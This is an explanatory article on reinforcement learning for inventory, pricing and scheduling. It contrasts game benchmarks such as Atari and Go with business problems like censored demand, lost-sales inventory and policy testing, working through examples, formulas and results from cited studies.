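# Reinforcement learning for inventory, pricing and scheduling: from game benchmarks to deployed economic systems

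## What reinforcement learning is, and how stock and price decisions differ from games

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a decision rule by trial and error, aiming to maximize the rewards it collects over time. The program acts, receives a number that measures how well things went, and over many rounds shifts toward the actions that led to higher numbers, without being given a list of correct answers. The subject grew out of experiments on animal learning, early chess and checkers programs, and optimal control, the mathematics of steering a system over time. It became famous in the 2010s, when its programs beat people at Atari video games and the board game Go. Companies have since used the same methods to order stock, match drivers with passengers, bid for advertisements and set prices.

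*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) lists inventory control among the examples in Richard Bellman's 1957 book on dynamic programming, a way of solving decisions that unfold in stages. Dynamic programming requires knowing all the probabilities in advance, and the problem has to be small enough for a computer to go through every situation. Reinforcement learning has neither requirement, because it learns from sampled experience and updates its estimates only for the situations it encounters.

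### The Markov decision process

The standard way to write down such a problem is the Markov decision process. Time runs in steps. At step $t$ the decision-maker, which the field calls the agent, observes a *state* $s_t$: whatever it knows now that bears on what comes next. It picks an *action* $a_t$ and collects a *reward* $r_t$. The world then moves to a new state according to a *transition* rule $P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$, which gives the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that the current state and action fix those probabilities by themselves, so the earlier history adds nothing. A *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 shrinks rewards that lie further off. A *policy* is a rule that turns the state into an action, and the aim is to find the policy with the largest expected total

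$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots\right].$$

One can also read the discount factor $\gamma$ as the chance that the process continues for another step. The agent then plans over roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World*). For example, a shop that orders daily plans about a hundred days ahead if it sets $\gamma=0.99$, but only about ten if it sets $\gamma=0.9$.

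If the action does not affect the next state, the problem reduces to a *contextual bandit*, a series of separate one-step decisions. Testing two prices for an e-book on a website is close to this case because the site never runs out of copies. Inventory decisions almost never fit it, because unsold stock carries over to the next day.

### How the learning works

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in his 1989 thesis, keeps a table of values $Q(s,a)$. Each entry estimates the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards. Each step brings a reward $r$ and leads to a next state $s'$, where the agent can choose among actions $b$. The program then corrects one entry:

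$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\left(r+\gamma\max_{b}Q(s',b)\right).$$

Suppose the entry for "five on the shelf, order ten" is 50, the day's profit is 8, the best entry for the next morning's state is 60, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The new estimate from that day is $8+0.9\times 60=62$. With a learning rate $\alpha$ of 0.1, the entry moves a tenth of the way there, to 51.2. This update doesn't require knowing the probability of any level of demand. The formula also uses the best next action whether or not the agent takes it, so the agent can learn about a good policy while following a worse one.

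A table stops being practical once there are too many states to list. The deep Q-network, or DQN, replaces it with a neural network whose weights $\theta$ compute $Q$ from a description of the state. Training adjusts the weights to shrink the squared gap between the network's estimate and the evidence from each step:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(Q_\theta(s,a)-r-\gamma\max_{b}Q_{\theta^-}(s',b)\right)^2\right].$$

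Here $\theta^-$ is an older, frozen copy of the weights, which keeps the target from changing with every update. DQN also stores past steps and trains on random samples of them, because consecutive steps are too similar to make good training data.

Policy-gradient methods skip the table of values and adjust the policy itself. A network gives each action a probability $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$. The agent acts, adds up the discounted reward $G_t$ that followed, and updates

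$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,G_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t).$$

The gradient is the direction that makes the chosen action more likely, and the larger the return, the larger the step in that direction. Policy gradient methods suit prices and order quantities, which can take thousands of values, because Q-learning has to search all of them for the maximum at every update. The drawback is that the updates are noisy. A day's sales may be high for reasons unrelated to that day's decision, and one oversized step can ruin a working policy. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), from 2017, limits the damage by removing the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction in one update. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), from 2015, handles continuous actions with two networks, a critic that estimates $Q$ and an actor that outputs a single action and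 is trained to shift it toward higher estimates.

### What the game results had in common

In 2015 Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind trained one DQN design on 49 Atari games, using only the screen pixels and the score, and it passed human level on 29 of them. It did badly where rewards were rare and plans had to be long, as in *Montezuma's Revenge*. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo, which had started from 30 million positions played by human experts, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one. A year later AlphaGo Zero used no human games and overtook that version after 72 hours of playing against itself. In 2019 DeepMind first described MuZero, which mastered both Go and Atari without access to the rules by learning its own model of them from play.

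The programs achieved these results under favorable conditions. The rules were exact and never changed, even for MuZero, which had to discover them. Losing a game had no consequences, and the next one started from a clean board. A program could play as many games as its computers allowed, and the score was the goal itself. Rawat calls this position "simulator omnipotence". Gazi and colleagues reduce these conditions to two: extensive interaction with the target environment or a faithful simulator of it, and an environment that barely changes. Their example is a program that beat champion players of the racing game *Gran Turismo*. Its developers trained it entirely in simulation and then froze it, since the cars and tracks would keep behaving the same way.

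### Stock control as a decision process

In its simplest form the ordering problem fits the frame neatly. The state is the stock on hand $y_t$, the action is the order $q_t$, and then demand $d_t$ arrives. If goods come at once and disappointed customers leave, the stock update equation is

$$y_{t+1}=\max(y_t+q_t-d_t,\;0).$$

*Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management* (Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Amazon, defines the reward as revenue from units sold minus the purchase cost, a penalty for each missed sale, and a holding cost for each leftover unit. The model doesn't let stock fall below zero, which assumes that unmet demand is lost. Older theory often lets unmet demand wait in a backlog, which makes the mathematics easier, but the paper cites a finding that only about 17% of customers put off their purchase when an item is out of stock.

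Pricing uses the same framework, except that the action changes demand. In the ordering problem, demand is an *exogenous input* because the number of people who want a kettle on Tuesday does not depend on how many are in the warehouse. A company can therefore test a new ordering rule on last year's demand. It cannot test new prices this way directly, because last year's records contain only what customers bought at last year's prices.

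Take a single period, where the answer is exact. This is the *newsvendor* problem, after a seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many people will want one. Let each unit short cost 0.9 and each unit left over cost 0.1. Consider adding one more unit to a stock of $y$, and write $F(y)$ for the probability that demand is at most $y$. With probability $1-F(y)$ someone wants the extra unit, which saves 0.9. With probability $F(y)$ it stays on the shelf and costs 0.1. Adding units pays until the two sides balance:

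$$0.9\,(1-F(y))=0.1\,F(y)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad F(y)=\frac{0.9}{0.9+0.1}=0.9.$$

The target is the 90th percentile of demand because the *critical fractile*, the shortage cost divided by the sum of both costs, is 0.9. If demand is normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, that percentile is about 126 units, or 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. A shop that ordered the average, 100 units, would have an expected cost of about 8.0 per period, compared with about 3.5 at 126. With instant delivery, steady demand and no fixed charge per order, the one-period target stays optimal over many periods. Topping stock up to the same target each time is called a *base-stock policy*.

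### Where a business departs from a game

So a problem that looks like a candidate for machine learning has a solution that fits on one line, provided the shop knows the distribution of demand and nothing else gets in the way. Usually something does. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, drew up a list of nine obstacles from work on robots, healthcare and recommender systems:

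- little data from the live system
- delays
- very large sets of states and actions
- constraints that the system must not break
- partial or shifting views of the world
- several goals, or vague ones
- the need to act fast
- training from fixed logs
- policies that operators can understand

Speed is not a problem for a nightly stock order, but it is for an advertising auction. Most of the other difficulties apply, some in forms specific to commerce.

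A shop's sales records give it only **censored demand**, because sales are the smaller of demand and stock. When the shop sells out, it learns only that demand was at least as high as its stock. In the newsvendor example, suppose the shop has always stocked 100 and sells out on half its days. The 90th percentile of its sales is then 100, so a program that treats sales as demand will keep recommending 100, at more than twice the necessary cost. Even at the ideal stock of 126, the shop would sell out about one day in ten, and its records would still understate demand on those days.

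More censored sales data may not improve ordering decisions. *What is the Value of Censored Data?* (Kumar and Mouchtaki, 2026) computes the worst-case regret of several ordering rules, meaning the largest expected extra cost over the best possible order, across all demand distributions within a fixed range. For the rule that treats sales as demand, more censored records can increase this regret. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, a statistical correction for censoring, does better, but its worst-case regret levels off after a few tens of observations.

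Their analysis takes past stock levels as given. Chen, Jin and Qin (2026), in *The Data Debt of Stockouts*, allow for a manager who stocked up when an unrecorded forecast predicted a busy day. In their example, demand is either zero or one. The log shows zero demand on 20% of days and demand of one on another 20%. On the remaining 60% the shelf was empty, so demand is unknown. If the hidden days may differ strongly from the visible ones, the true share of zero-demand days could be anywhere from 25% to 75%. Placing an order costs 0.30, a leftover unit 0.20 and a missed sale 0.80, so ordering is right if the share is 25% and wrong if it is 75%. The wrong choice costs an extra 0.25 in either case. Even an infinitely long log with the same proportions would not settle whether to order, whereas an Atari player can see the score.

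Unlike the rules of Go, the conditions a shop faces drift as tastes, seasons and competitors change. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues trained policies for simulated robots, then altered details such as the length of a limb, and in many cases the policy failed completely. For a shop, drift and censoring make each other worse. Sales records are censored when they don't show demand above the amount stocked. One remedy for drift is to compare recent demand with older demand and start learning afresh when the two differ, but *Learning When to Restart* (2025) points out that censored records allow only part of this comparison. A shop that stocks 100 units and sells out daily cannot tell from its sales whether demand has risen from 110 to 150.

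Exploration costs the shop money, because to learn how much demand it is missing, it has to order more than looks sensible and pay for the leftovers. *Learning in structured MDPs with convex cost functions* (2019) and *Thompson Sampling for Repeated Newsvendor* (2025) both treat this trade-off as central. Kumar and Mouchtaki found that a little exploration can help a lot. With 50 observations, replacing one censored record with a day of deliberate overstocking cut the Kaplan–Meier rule's worst-case regret by about 23.5%, and five such days cut it by about 61%. These are guarantees against the least favorable demand, so the typical saving in a real shop could be quite different.

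Stock and price decisions also generate much less data than games do. When DQN learned to play Atari games, it kept a store of a million past steps. A shop that orders one product once a day would need more than 2,700 years to fill that store, so any practical system has to pool experience across products or train in a simulator.

Stock and price decisions are subject to hard constraints, such as warehouse capacity, budgets, suppliers' minimum orders and legal limits on some prices. A game program does not face such constraints because the rules exclude illegal moves. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues formulate the problem as maximizing reward while keeping several separate costs below set ceilings, and they note that operators often take the constraints for granted and never write them down. A simpler alternative is to penalize violations in the reward. When the researchers tried this, heavier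 penalties reduced violations but soon lowered performance on the original task.

**Delayed effects.** An order placed today may arrive in three weeks. This delay is called the *lead time*, and to decide well the agent must know what is already on its way. *Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsically Motivated Feedback Graph for Lost-sales Inventory Control* (2024) therefore defines the state as the stock on hand together with every outstanding order. If each order can be anything from 0 to 20 units, a lead time of four periods gives 9,261 possible combinations of outstanding orders for each stock level, and a lead time of ten gives about 794 billion. This growth is the main reason why a problem that otherwise has a one-line solution becomes hard, and why researchers turned to neural networks for it.

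When DeepMind took on Go, the best programs had stalled below professional strength. Businesses, by contrast, have decades of operations research to draw on, and their existing methods may already be close to the best available. Maggiar and colleagues tested a learned policy on 100,000 simulated products in a simple setting where the optimal rule is known. The policy learned the order-up-to rule from 32 past demand figures per product, without being told it, and earned an average reward of 4,548.95, 0.4% below the optimum of 4,567.58. A textbook rule using the same 32 figures earned the same reward, though it also knew which family of distributions the demand came from. A company already using that rule would have gained nothing by switching. Rawat's simulations similarly show that where exact dynamic programming is feasible, it generally matches or beats the learned alternatives. The case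 for reinforcement learning therefore has to rest on problems where the exact method doesn't work.

In a market, other agents react to a seller's decisions. Rivals change their prices, customers learn to wait for sales, and two sellers can both do well by keeping prices high at buyers' expense. Go also has an opponent, but a program can play that opponent itself, and one side's gain is the other's loss. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues do not list reacting agents as a separate difficulty. Garau-Luis, Crawley and Cameron (2021), in *Evaluating the progress of Deep Reinforcement Learning in the real world*, added settings with several agents to a longer list, and complained that researchers were still testing most proposed remedies only in simulation.

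Winning is what the makers of a Go program want, so it can serve as the reward. A retailer wants profit, loyal customers, low waste and no scandals, and must combine these into one number. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues report that much of the work of deploying reinforcement learning goes into deciding how to trade off such goals. Even the simple inventory reward contains a guess, because the penalty for a missed sale is meant to cover the customer's annoyance and lost future business, which no ledger records. In the newsvendor example, lowering the shortage cost from 0.9 to 0.4 lowers the critical fractile from 0.9 to 0.8 and the target from 126 units to 117. A learning program would find either target equally well, and nothing in its training would show that the cost was wrong.

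## How game results are scored and how a business tests a policy

An Atari game calculates a score automatically, which makes it a convenient test. Researchers still have to decide how long a program may practice, how to compare a game where people reach 30 points with one where they reach 70,000, and how many times to repeat the training. Each decision can change which method scores best. Testing an ordering or pricing policy involves similar decisions, and a company must also find out whether the result holds in its actual operations.

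### From a game screen to a percentage

Programs play Atari 2600 games through the Arcade Learning Environment, which connects them to an emulator of the console. The standard training run lasts 200 million screen frames, which is 38 days of play at the console's 60 frames a second, not the 38 hours given in Castro's (2025) *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*. The program chooses an action every fourth frame, so it makes 50 million decisions. A newer benchmark, Atari 100k, allows 100,000 decisions on each of 26 games, or just under two hours of play per game.

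Points in different games are not comparable, so researchers convert them into a *human-normalized score*. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) gives the formula as

$$\text{HNS}=\frac{A-R}{|H-R|},$$

where $A$ is the agent's average score, $R$ the score of random play and $H$ the score of a human. Suppose random play earns 100 points, the human 1,100 and the agent 2,100. The agent is 2,000 points ahead of random play and the human 1,000, so the agent's score is 200%.

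A given percentage means different things in different games. According to the reference values in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026), random play earns 1.7 points in *Breakout* and the human earns 30.5, so an agent needs only about 59 points for 200%. In *Pong*, random play earns −20.7 points and the human earns 14.6. A game of *Pong* ends at 21 points, so the highest possible score is 118%.

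The human in the formula is a professional game tester from DeepMind's 2015 study, not a champion. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) reports that the median world record is about 4,400% on the same scale. Rainbow, a successor to DQN that was considered superhuman, had a median score of about 200%.

Researchers then reduce dozens of games to one number. Suppose eight games give results of 0, 0, 10, 90, 110, 130, 200 and 5,060%. The mean is 700%, almost all of it from one game. The median is 100%, and it would still be 100% if the 10% result fell to zero. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters and averages the rest. Here it is 85%. Outliers this large do occur in real results, and two of the programs in the paper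 scored above 5,000% on *James Bond*.

The published score also differs from what the program learned to maximize. During training, researchers usually clip every reward to the range from −1 to 1, so a gain of 1,000 points counts the same as a gain of one. They also discount later rewards but report the undiscounted total. Some software libraries end a training episode when the player loses a life and others don't, and Castro showed that this setting alone can change results a great deal.

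### What repeating the training revealed

A random seed is the number that starts a computer's random-number generator. It determines, among other things, the network's initial weights and the random moves the agent tries. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) used TRPO, a predecessor of PPO, to train a simulated running robot ten times, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016), so a researcher comparing two algorithms with five runs each could mistake a difference caused by the seeds for an improvement.

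Details that papers often leave out can also change scores greatly. Three published implementations of TRPO, with the same network size, averaged 1,939, 834 and 205 points on the running robot. On a simulated hopping robot, PPO scored 2,790 with two layers of 64 units and 61 with layers of 400 and 300 units. Henderson and colleagues also found papers that reported only the best few of their runs. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) points out that all the deep reinforcement learning papers they reviewed, including their own, used five seeds or fewer.

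Agarwal and colleagues measured how much such small samples can mislead. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on the Atari 100k games, then repeatedly drew small sets of those runs to see what a paper with only a few runs might have reported. Most papers on this benchmark had used three or five runs, but a reliable median takes 50 to 100. Few laboratories can do that many, because at the full training length, five runs on some 50 games already take more than 1,000 days of computing on one graphics processor. Some papers had also reported the highest score reached during training instead of the score at the end. When Agarwal and colleagues scored an older method, DER, by the procedure used for the newer CURL, DER came out far ahead of CURL's published result, reversing the original comparison.

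Confidence intervals show how precisely a set of runs estimates the average, but a company that deploys a single trained policy needs to know how often a run goes badly. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) ran PPO 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. On one task, swinging up a pendulum, about 30% of the runs failed, and the usual band of one standard deviation around the mean did not extend low enough to include them. They propose showing the 5th and 95th percentiles instead.

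Comparisons also go wrong when researchers take more care with one method than another. Castro recalls that SimPLe's developers reported beating Rainbow on Atari 100k, until other researchers tuned Rainbow properly and found it significantly stronger. The problem has persisted. *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* (2026) traces incorrect conclusions in five years of work on that benchmark to the omission of a core algorithm from the comparisons. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), Omi, Bae and colleagues tested ten methods that learn from recorded data, trying about 200 settings for most combinations of method and dataset. Tuning changed the methods' ranking as well as their scores. Plain imitation of the recorded behavior, which often sits near the bottom of published rankings, became substantially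 more competitive.

### Two criticisms of benchmark research

By 2025 many researchers considered Atari saturated, since programs had passed the human reference even when limited to two hours of play. Castro, who works at Google DeepMind, thinks the games are still useful, but he argues that nobody needs a better Atari player and that a ranking by average score doesn't show which method will work on a new problem. In his test, the ranking of DQN and Rainbow depended on the choice of games. Researchers once tuned their methods on a few games and tested them on others, but now many do both on the same set. He wants separate sets for tuning and testing, and analysis of each game's results. He defends Atari partly because professional designers made the games for people to enjoy, so no researcher could have shaped them to suit an algorithm.

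Mannor and Tamar (2023), in *Towards Deployable RL*, criticize benchmarks more harshly. Researchers compete to make algorithms learn from fewer samples, though in practice computing can be cheap compared with engineers' time. Standard test software supplies the states, actions and rewards, but choosing them is a critical part of a real project. Well-funded laboratories can do more tuning, and papers almost never report failures. Mannor and Tamar called reinforcement learning "uneconomical to deploy" and proposed replacing benchmarks with challenges whose solutions would be valuable in themselves.

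Their essay deliberately gives no examples, so it offers only experienced opinion. It is also partly out of date, since Rawat's 2026 survey documents working systems in advertising, ride-hailing, inventory and several other areas. But nearly all of these systems belong to a handful of very large technology companies, where a tiny gain can pay for a specialist team. This suggests the economic complaint still holds for most firms.

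### Habits that flatter a method

Several habits from game research do more damage in operations, where a company may spend money on the strength of the result.

Tuning a policy on the test environment inflates its reported results. If a researcher tries fifty settings on last year's demand and reports the best one's profit on the same data, part of that profit is due to chance features of that year. The researcher can avoid this by tuning on one period and testing on a later one that was not used for tuning.

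Developers can safely test a Go program in the simulator it trained in because the simulator is the game. A simulated shop is built on guesses about demand, deliveries and customers. If those guesses are wrong, a policy can learn to exploit the errors, and its test score in the same simulator will overstate its skill.

Comparing a learned policy with a weak or untuned baseline can exaggerate its savings. In the newsvendor example, a shop that orders average demand pays about 8.0 per period, and one that orders the right percentile of demand pays about 3.5. A learned policy that costs 3.6 would be 55% cheaper than the first shop's policy but slightly more expensive than the second's.

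Reporting only the best seed can overstate a policy's gain. If ten training runs are equally good and their measured gains scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 2%, the best of the ten will show a gain of about 3% on average. A company may reasonably train ten policies and deploy the best, provided it measures that policy again on fresh data. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends running several seeds and keeping enough records to repeat each one.

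A comparison of policies can mislead if it leaves out the work of tuning them. Omi and colleagues used nearly a million GPU hours on their comparison. Few companies would use that much, but a learned policy requires choosing a network design, a learning rate and many other settings, while a base-stock rule for one product has a single number to set. If demand drifts, the company may have to repeat some of that work.

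### The tests a business can run

The cheapest test is a *simulator score*, the average result of a policy over many simulated days. The score doesn't reflect anything the simulator leaves out. *Experimental Designs for Multi-Item Multi-Period Inventory Control* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a serious limit for stock decisions, because sales records show little of what customers do after a product runs out.

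A *backtest* runs the policy on recorded days instead of artificial ones and estimates what it would have earned. The test is fair only if the policy's decisions could not have changed the recorded data, so it suits ordering, after a correction for lost sales, better than pricing. It also covers only one history, so a policy may look good because of a single unusual season.

*Off-policy evaluation* uses the logged decisions of an older policy to estimate how a new one would perform. It often gives more weight to cases where the old policy acted as the new one would. It needs no live trial, but the log holds little evidence about actions the old policy never took or situations it never reached.

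All three leave the live business untouched. In a *randomized test*, or A/B test, the company randomly assigns customers, products or stores to the old or new policy and compares the results. Randomization removes most other explanations for a difference, but the comparison is reliable only if treating one unit doesn't affect another. This condition fails when products share a warehouse. If the new policy orders more of the treated products, less room remains for the others, which then do worse than they would have without the test. Studies cited by Chen and colleagues found that the resulting bias can be as large as the effect itself.

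A *switchback experiment* avoids this by putting the whole market on one policy at a time and alternating between the two at random or on a schedule. DiDi, a Chinese ride-hailing company, tested its dispatching this way. The method also suits prices, since running two price schemes side by side would distort the market. Its weakness is *carryover*, where one policy's effects last into the other's turn. For example, extra stock that the new policy ordered on Monday is still on the shelf on Tuesday, when the old policy is in use again. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022) shows that when these effects fade exponentially, the error in a standard switchback shrinks no faster than the inverse of the cube root of the test's length. Halving the error can therefore take a test eight times as long, compared with four times for an average of independent observations. Discarding the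 data from just after each switch helps considerably. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) shows how to estimate from data how long the carryover lasts.

Slow effects are a particular problem for inventory. If an order takes three weeks to arrive, switching policies daily shows almost nothing about the order's effect. Longer slots require a longer experiment, and *Trustworthy Online Marketplace Experimentation with Budget-split Design* (2020) notes that a long experiment relies on the market staying much the same throughout. Daily or weekly cycles and other changes the company makes at the same time can also distort the comparison, according to *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024).

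Chen and colleagues worked out when tests of a new demand forecast overstate or understate its benefit in a warehouse with limited space. If the new forecast differs from the old mainly in its average level, randomizing by product tends to overstate the benefit and a switchback tends to understate it, so a company that ran both could expect the true benefit to lie between the two estimates. If the forecasts differ mainly in how widely their errors vary, the switchback typically overstates the benefit, while randomizing by product is close to right when there are many products. Their model assumes instant delivery, so these results may not hold when lead times are long.

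A company that cannot randomize can use *difference-in-differences*. Suppose the stockout rate falls from 10% to 7% for products on the new policy and from 9% to 8% for similar products on the old one. The estimated effect is a reduction of two percentage points, which is the three-point fall minus the one-point fall that seems to have happened anyway. This assumes that the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, which nobody can observe. If managers chose the treated products because they looked promising or had just had a bad month, the estimate may attribute to the policy a change that would have happened without it. Interference can also bias the estimate when the two groups share customers or space.

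### How large the gains are

In Rawat's survey, the reported changes range from a fraction of a percent to a few percent in tests against live controls, and from tens of percent to more than one hundred percent in simulations and backtests. YouTube, for instance, increased watch time by 0.85% when it improved a learned component of its video recommender. A gain of that size is worth a lot of money to YouTube, but a small shop would not notice it in its accounts.

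The two ranges mostly describe different systems, so they don't show how much any one policy's gains shrink in deployment. Live tests usually compare a policy with a method that engineers have refined for years, while simulations often use a simpler baseline. One system in the survey, DeepMind's MuZero-RC, has results from both settings. It decides how finely to encode each frame of a video. On test clips it used 6.28% fewer bits than the standard encoder at the same quality, and on a portion of YouTube's live traffic it saved an average of 4%.

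Some live tests in the survey found improvements well above a few percent. A learned controller cut the energy use of cooling plants at two commercial sites by 9% and 13% in tests that alternated daily with the existing controller. On Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, a one-week test of a learned ranking score raised sales of newly listed items by 18%. That figure covers only new items, which have little sales history for a conventional ranking to use, and a week is too short to show whether the gain lasts.

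## The lost-sales inventory problem: a textbook test against simple rules

A live test can show that a new policy beats the current one, but not how far both fall short of the best possible policy. Researchers can measure that gap on small textbook problems, because a computer can calculate the optimal cost exactly. One of these, the lost-sales problem, has become a standard test for reinforcement learning. It is easy to state but hard to solve, and operations researchers have already found simple rules that do well on it.

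A shop sells one product. In each period $t$ it orders $q_t$ units, which arrive after a fixed lead time, and customers who find the shelf empty buy elsewhere. As in the newsvendor example, the shop pays for each leftover unit and each missed sale, and $c_t$ is the total for the period. The shop aims to minimize its long-run average cost.

### Why the lead time makes the problem hard

If customers were willing to wait for their goods, the shop could plan using only its *inventory position*, which is stock on hand plus stock on order, minus units owed to customers. Ordering enough to raise its position to a fixed target would be optimal. The inventory position is not enough to plan with when customers leave instead of waiting. Suppose two shops each have a position of 10 and face demand of five units a day. The first has ten units on the shelf. The second has an empty shelf and ten units arriving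 at the end of the second day. If customers wait, both shops finish that day with no stock and no units owed. If customers leave, the first shop still finishes with no stock, but the second has lost ten sales and has ten units left to sell.

The shop must therefore track every outstanding order and when it will arrive, and the number of possible states multiplies with each extra period of lead time. Dynamic programming can handle a lead time of four periods but not one of ten. Samuel Karlin and Herbert Scarf first studied the problem in 1958, and for over fifty years researchers generally considered it intractable for long lead times, according to *Optimality gap of constant-order policies decays exponentially in the lead time* (2014).

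### Base-stock rules and the cap

Researchers turned to heuristics, simple rules that work well without being exactly optimal. The obvious one is to use the base-stock policy anyway. With a target of 120, 40 units on hand and 50 on order, the position is 90 and the shop orders 30. A *capped* base-stock policy adds an upper limit on each order:

$$q_t=\min\bigl(\text{cap},\ \max(\text{target}-\text{position},\,0)\bigr).$$

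With a cap of 20, the same shop orders 20.

The cap helps because, once the position has reached the target, a plain base-stock policy reorders whatever the shop sold in the last period. If a large delivery reaches an empty shelf, sales jump, the next order jumps with them, and another large delivery arrives one lead time later. The cap spreads the large order over several smaller ones.

An even simpler rule is to order the same quantity every period, whatever the stock. *Asymptotic Optimality of Constant-Order Policies for Lost Sales Inventory Models* (2012) proves that this rule becomes nearly optimal as the lead time grows. If an order takes thirty days to arrive, the shop's stock by then depends mostly on demand that hasn't happened yet, so today's stock is a poor guide to how much to order. Plain base-stock does well when a missed sale is very expensive, because a sensible shop then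 rarely runs out and it hardly matters whether customers would have waited.

The capped rule becomes a constant-order rule when its target is very high, because it then always orders the cap, and a plain base-stock rule when its cap is very high. Søren Glud Johansen and Anders Thorstenson introduced it in 2008, and Linwei Xin later proved that it approaches the optimum for long lead times. *Projected Inventory Level Policies for Lost Sales Inventory Systems* (2021) extends this result to cases where missed sales are very costly. A learned policy has to outperform this rule, whose two parameters a computer can tune well in seconds or minutes.

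### An Atari method on three inventory problems

Gijsbrechts, Boute and colleagues (2018), in *Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Improve Inventory Management?*, which a journal published in 2022, made the comparison with a method called asynchronous advantage actor-critic, or A3C. DeepMind had introduced it in 2016 and used it on Atari games. Its actor gives a probability to each possible order from 0 to 20 units, and its critic estimates the future cost $v(s)$ from each state. After each order the program computes

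$$\delta_t=c_t+\gamma\,v(s_{t+1})-v(s_t),$$

which compares what happened with what the critic expected. Suppose the critic expected a cost of 100, the period cost 6, and the discounted estimate for the next state is 90. Then $\delta_t$ is −4, and training makes that order more likely in similar states. Four copies of the program run side by side, each with its own simulated shop, and all update one shared network.

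The researchers took six small settings from earlier work, with an average demand of five units, a holding cost of 1 and a shortage cost of 4 or 9. They solved each by dynamic programming and measured how far each policy's cost lay above the optimum:

| Shortage cost | Lead time | A3C | Capped base-stock | Base-stock | Constant order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 3.2% | 0.2% | 5.5% | 19.8% |
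| 4 | 3 | 3.0% | 0.7% | 8.3% | 14.6% |
| 4 | 4 | 6.7% | 1.5% | 9.9% | 11.4% |
| 9 | 2 | 4.8% | 0.5% | 3.8% | 68.6% |
| 9 | 3 | 3.1% | 1.4% | 5.1% | 57.2% |
| 9 | 4 | 3.4% | 1.0% | 6.3% | 50.1% |

A3C beat plain base-stock in five of the six settings, with an average gap of 4.0% compared with 6.5%. A shop using plain base-stock would have saved money by switching to the learned policy, but it would have saved more by adding a cap to its existing rule. The capped rule's average gap was 0.9%, and its worst result was better than A3C's best.

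On larger versions, which dynamic programming could not solve, the methods mostly ranked the same. The capped rule stayed slightly ahead when average demand rose to 25, and it stayed ahead when lead times were random, even though the theory behind it assumes fixed ones. A3C did better when the lead time grew toward ten periods. Ordering five units every period, the same as average demand, makes stock pile up, and ordering four loses about a fifth of sales. The network had learned to alternate between four and five. After seeing this, the researchers wrote a rule that orders four units with some probability and five otherwise, and it matched A3C. So the network's advantage came from a rounding problem that would fade at higher volumes, though the learned policy did lead them to a rule they hadn't thought of.

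A3C did better on the other two problems. In *dual sourcing*, a company buys from a slow, cheap supplier and a fast, expensive one. A3C came within 2% of the optimum in all six settings, although a capped heuristic designed for the problem beat it every time. The *multi-echelon* problem has several levels of stock, here a warehouse that supplies ten shops. A3C cut costs by about 9% and 12% in two settings compared with a base-stock policy whose targets never change, but the optimum is unknown. A program from 1997 had already saved about 10% on the same problem, using 23 hand-designed summaries of the state that A3C didn't need. Choosing base-stock targets instead of raw orders also made the problem easier for A3C. Alibaba later built a similar structure into the network it uses for Tmall.

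Tuning was the expensive part. The researchers ran about 250 combinations of hyperparameters, the values chosen before training, for each of the twelve lost-sales and dual-sourcing settings. These roughly 3,000 runs took 24 processor-hours each and cost around $2,500 in cloud computing. Many produced useless policies, including some that never ordered anything. The gaps in the table are for the best run in each setting, measured again on long simulations, so a company that trained only once could have got a much worse policy. The months of skilled work probably matter more than the computing bill. Tuning became easier after the first problem because six of the nine hyperparameters could stay fixed for the other two problems.

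### Removing the noise

Because demand is random, one busy week can make the worse of two orders look better. Temizöz, Imdahl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deep Controlled Learning for Inventory Control* that this randomness is why general methods had struggled, and that no earlier deep reinforcement learning method had consistently beaten the capped rule on lost sales.

Their method, deep controlled learning, starts from an existing policy. It samples many states and, in each one, simulates the cost of placing each possible order and then following the existing policy. A neural network then learns to choose the order that had the lowest simulated cost in each state. This network becomes the new policy, and the procedure repeats.

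Two techniques reduce the number of simulations needed. The first tests every candidate order on the same random demand. Suppose the simulated cost has a standard deviation of 20, and ordering five is on average 0.5 cheaper than ordering six. Reducing the standard error of the difference to 0.25 takes 12,800 simulations per order if each order faces separate demand. If both face the same demand and their costs have a correlation of 0.99, 128 per order are enough. The second technique, sequential halving, gives every candidate a few simulations, drops the worse half, and runs more simulations on the rest.

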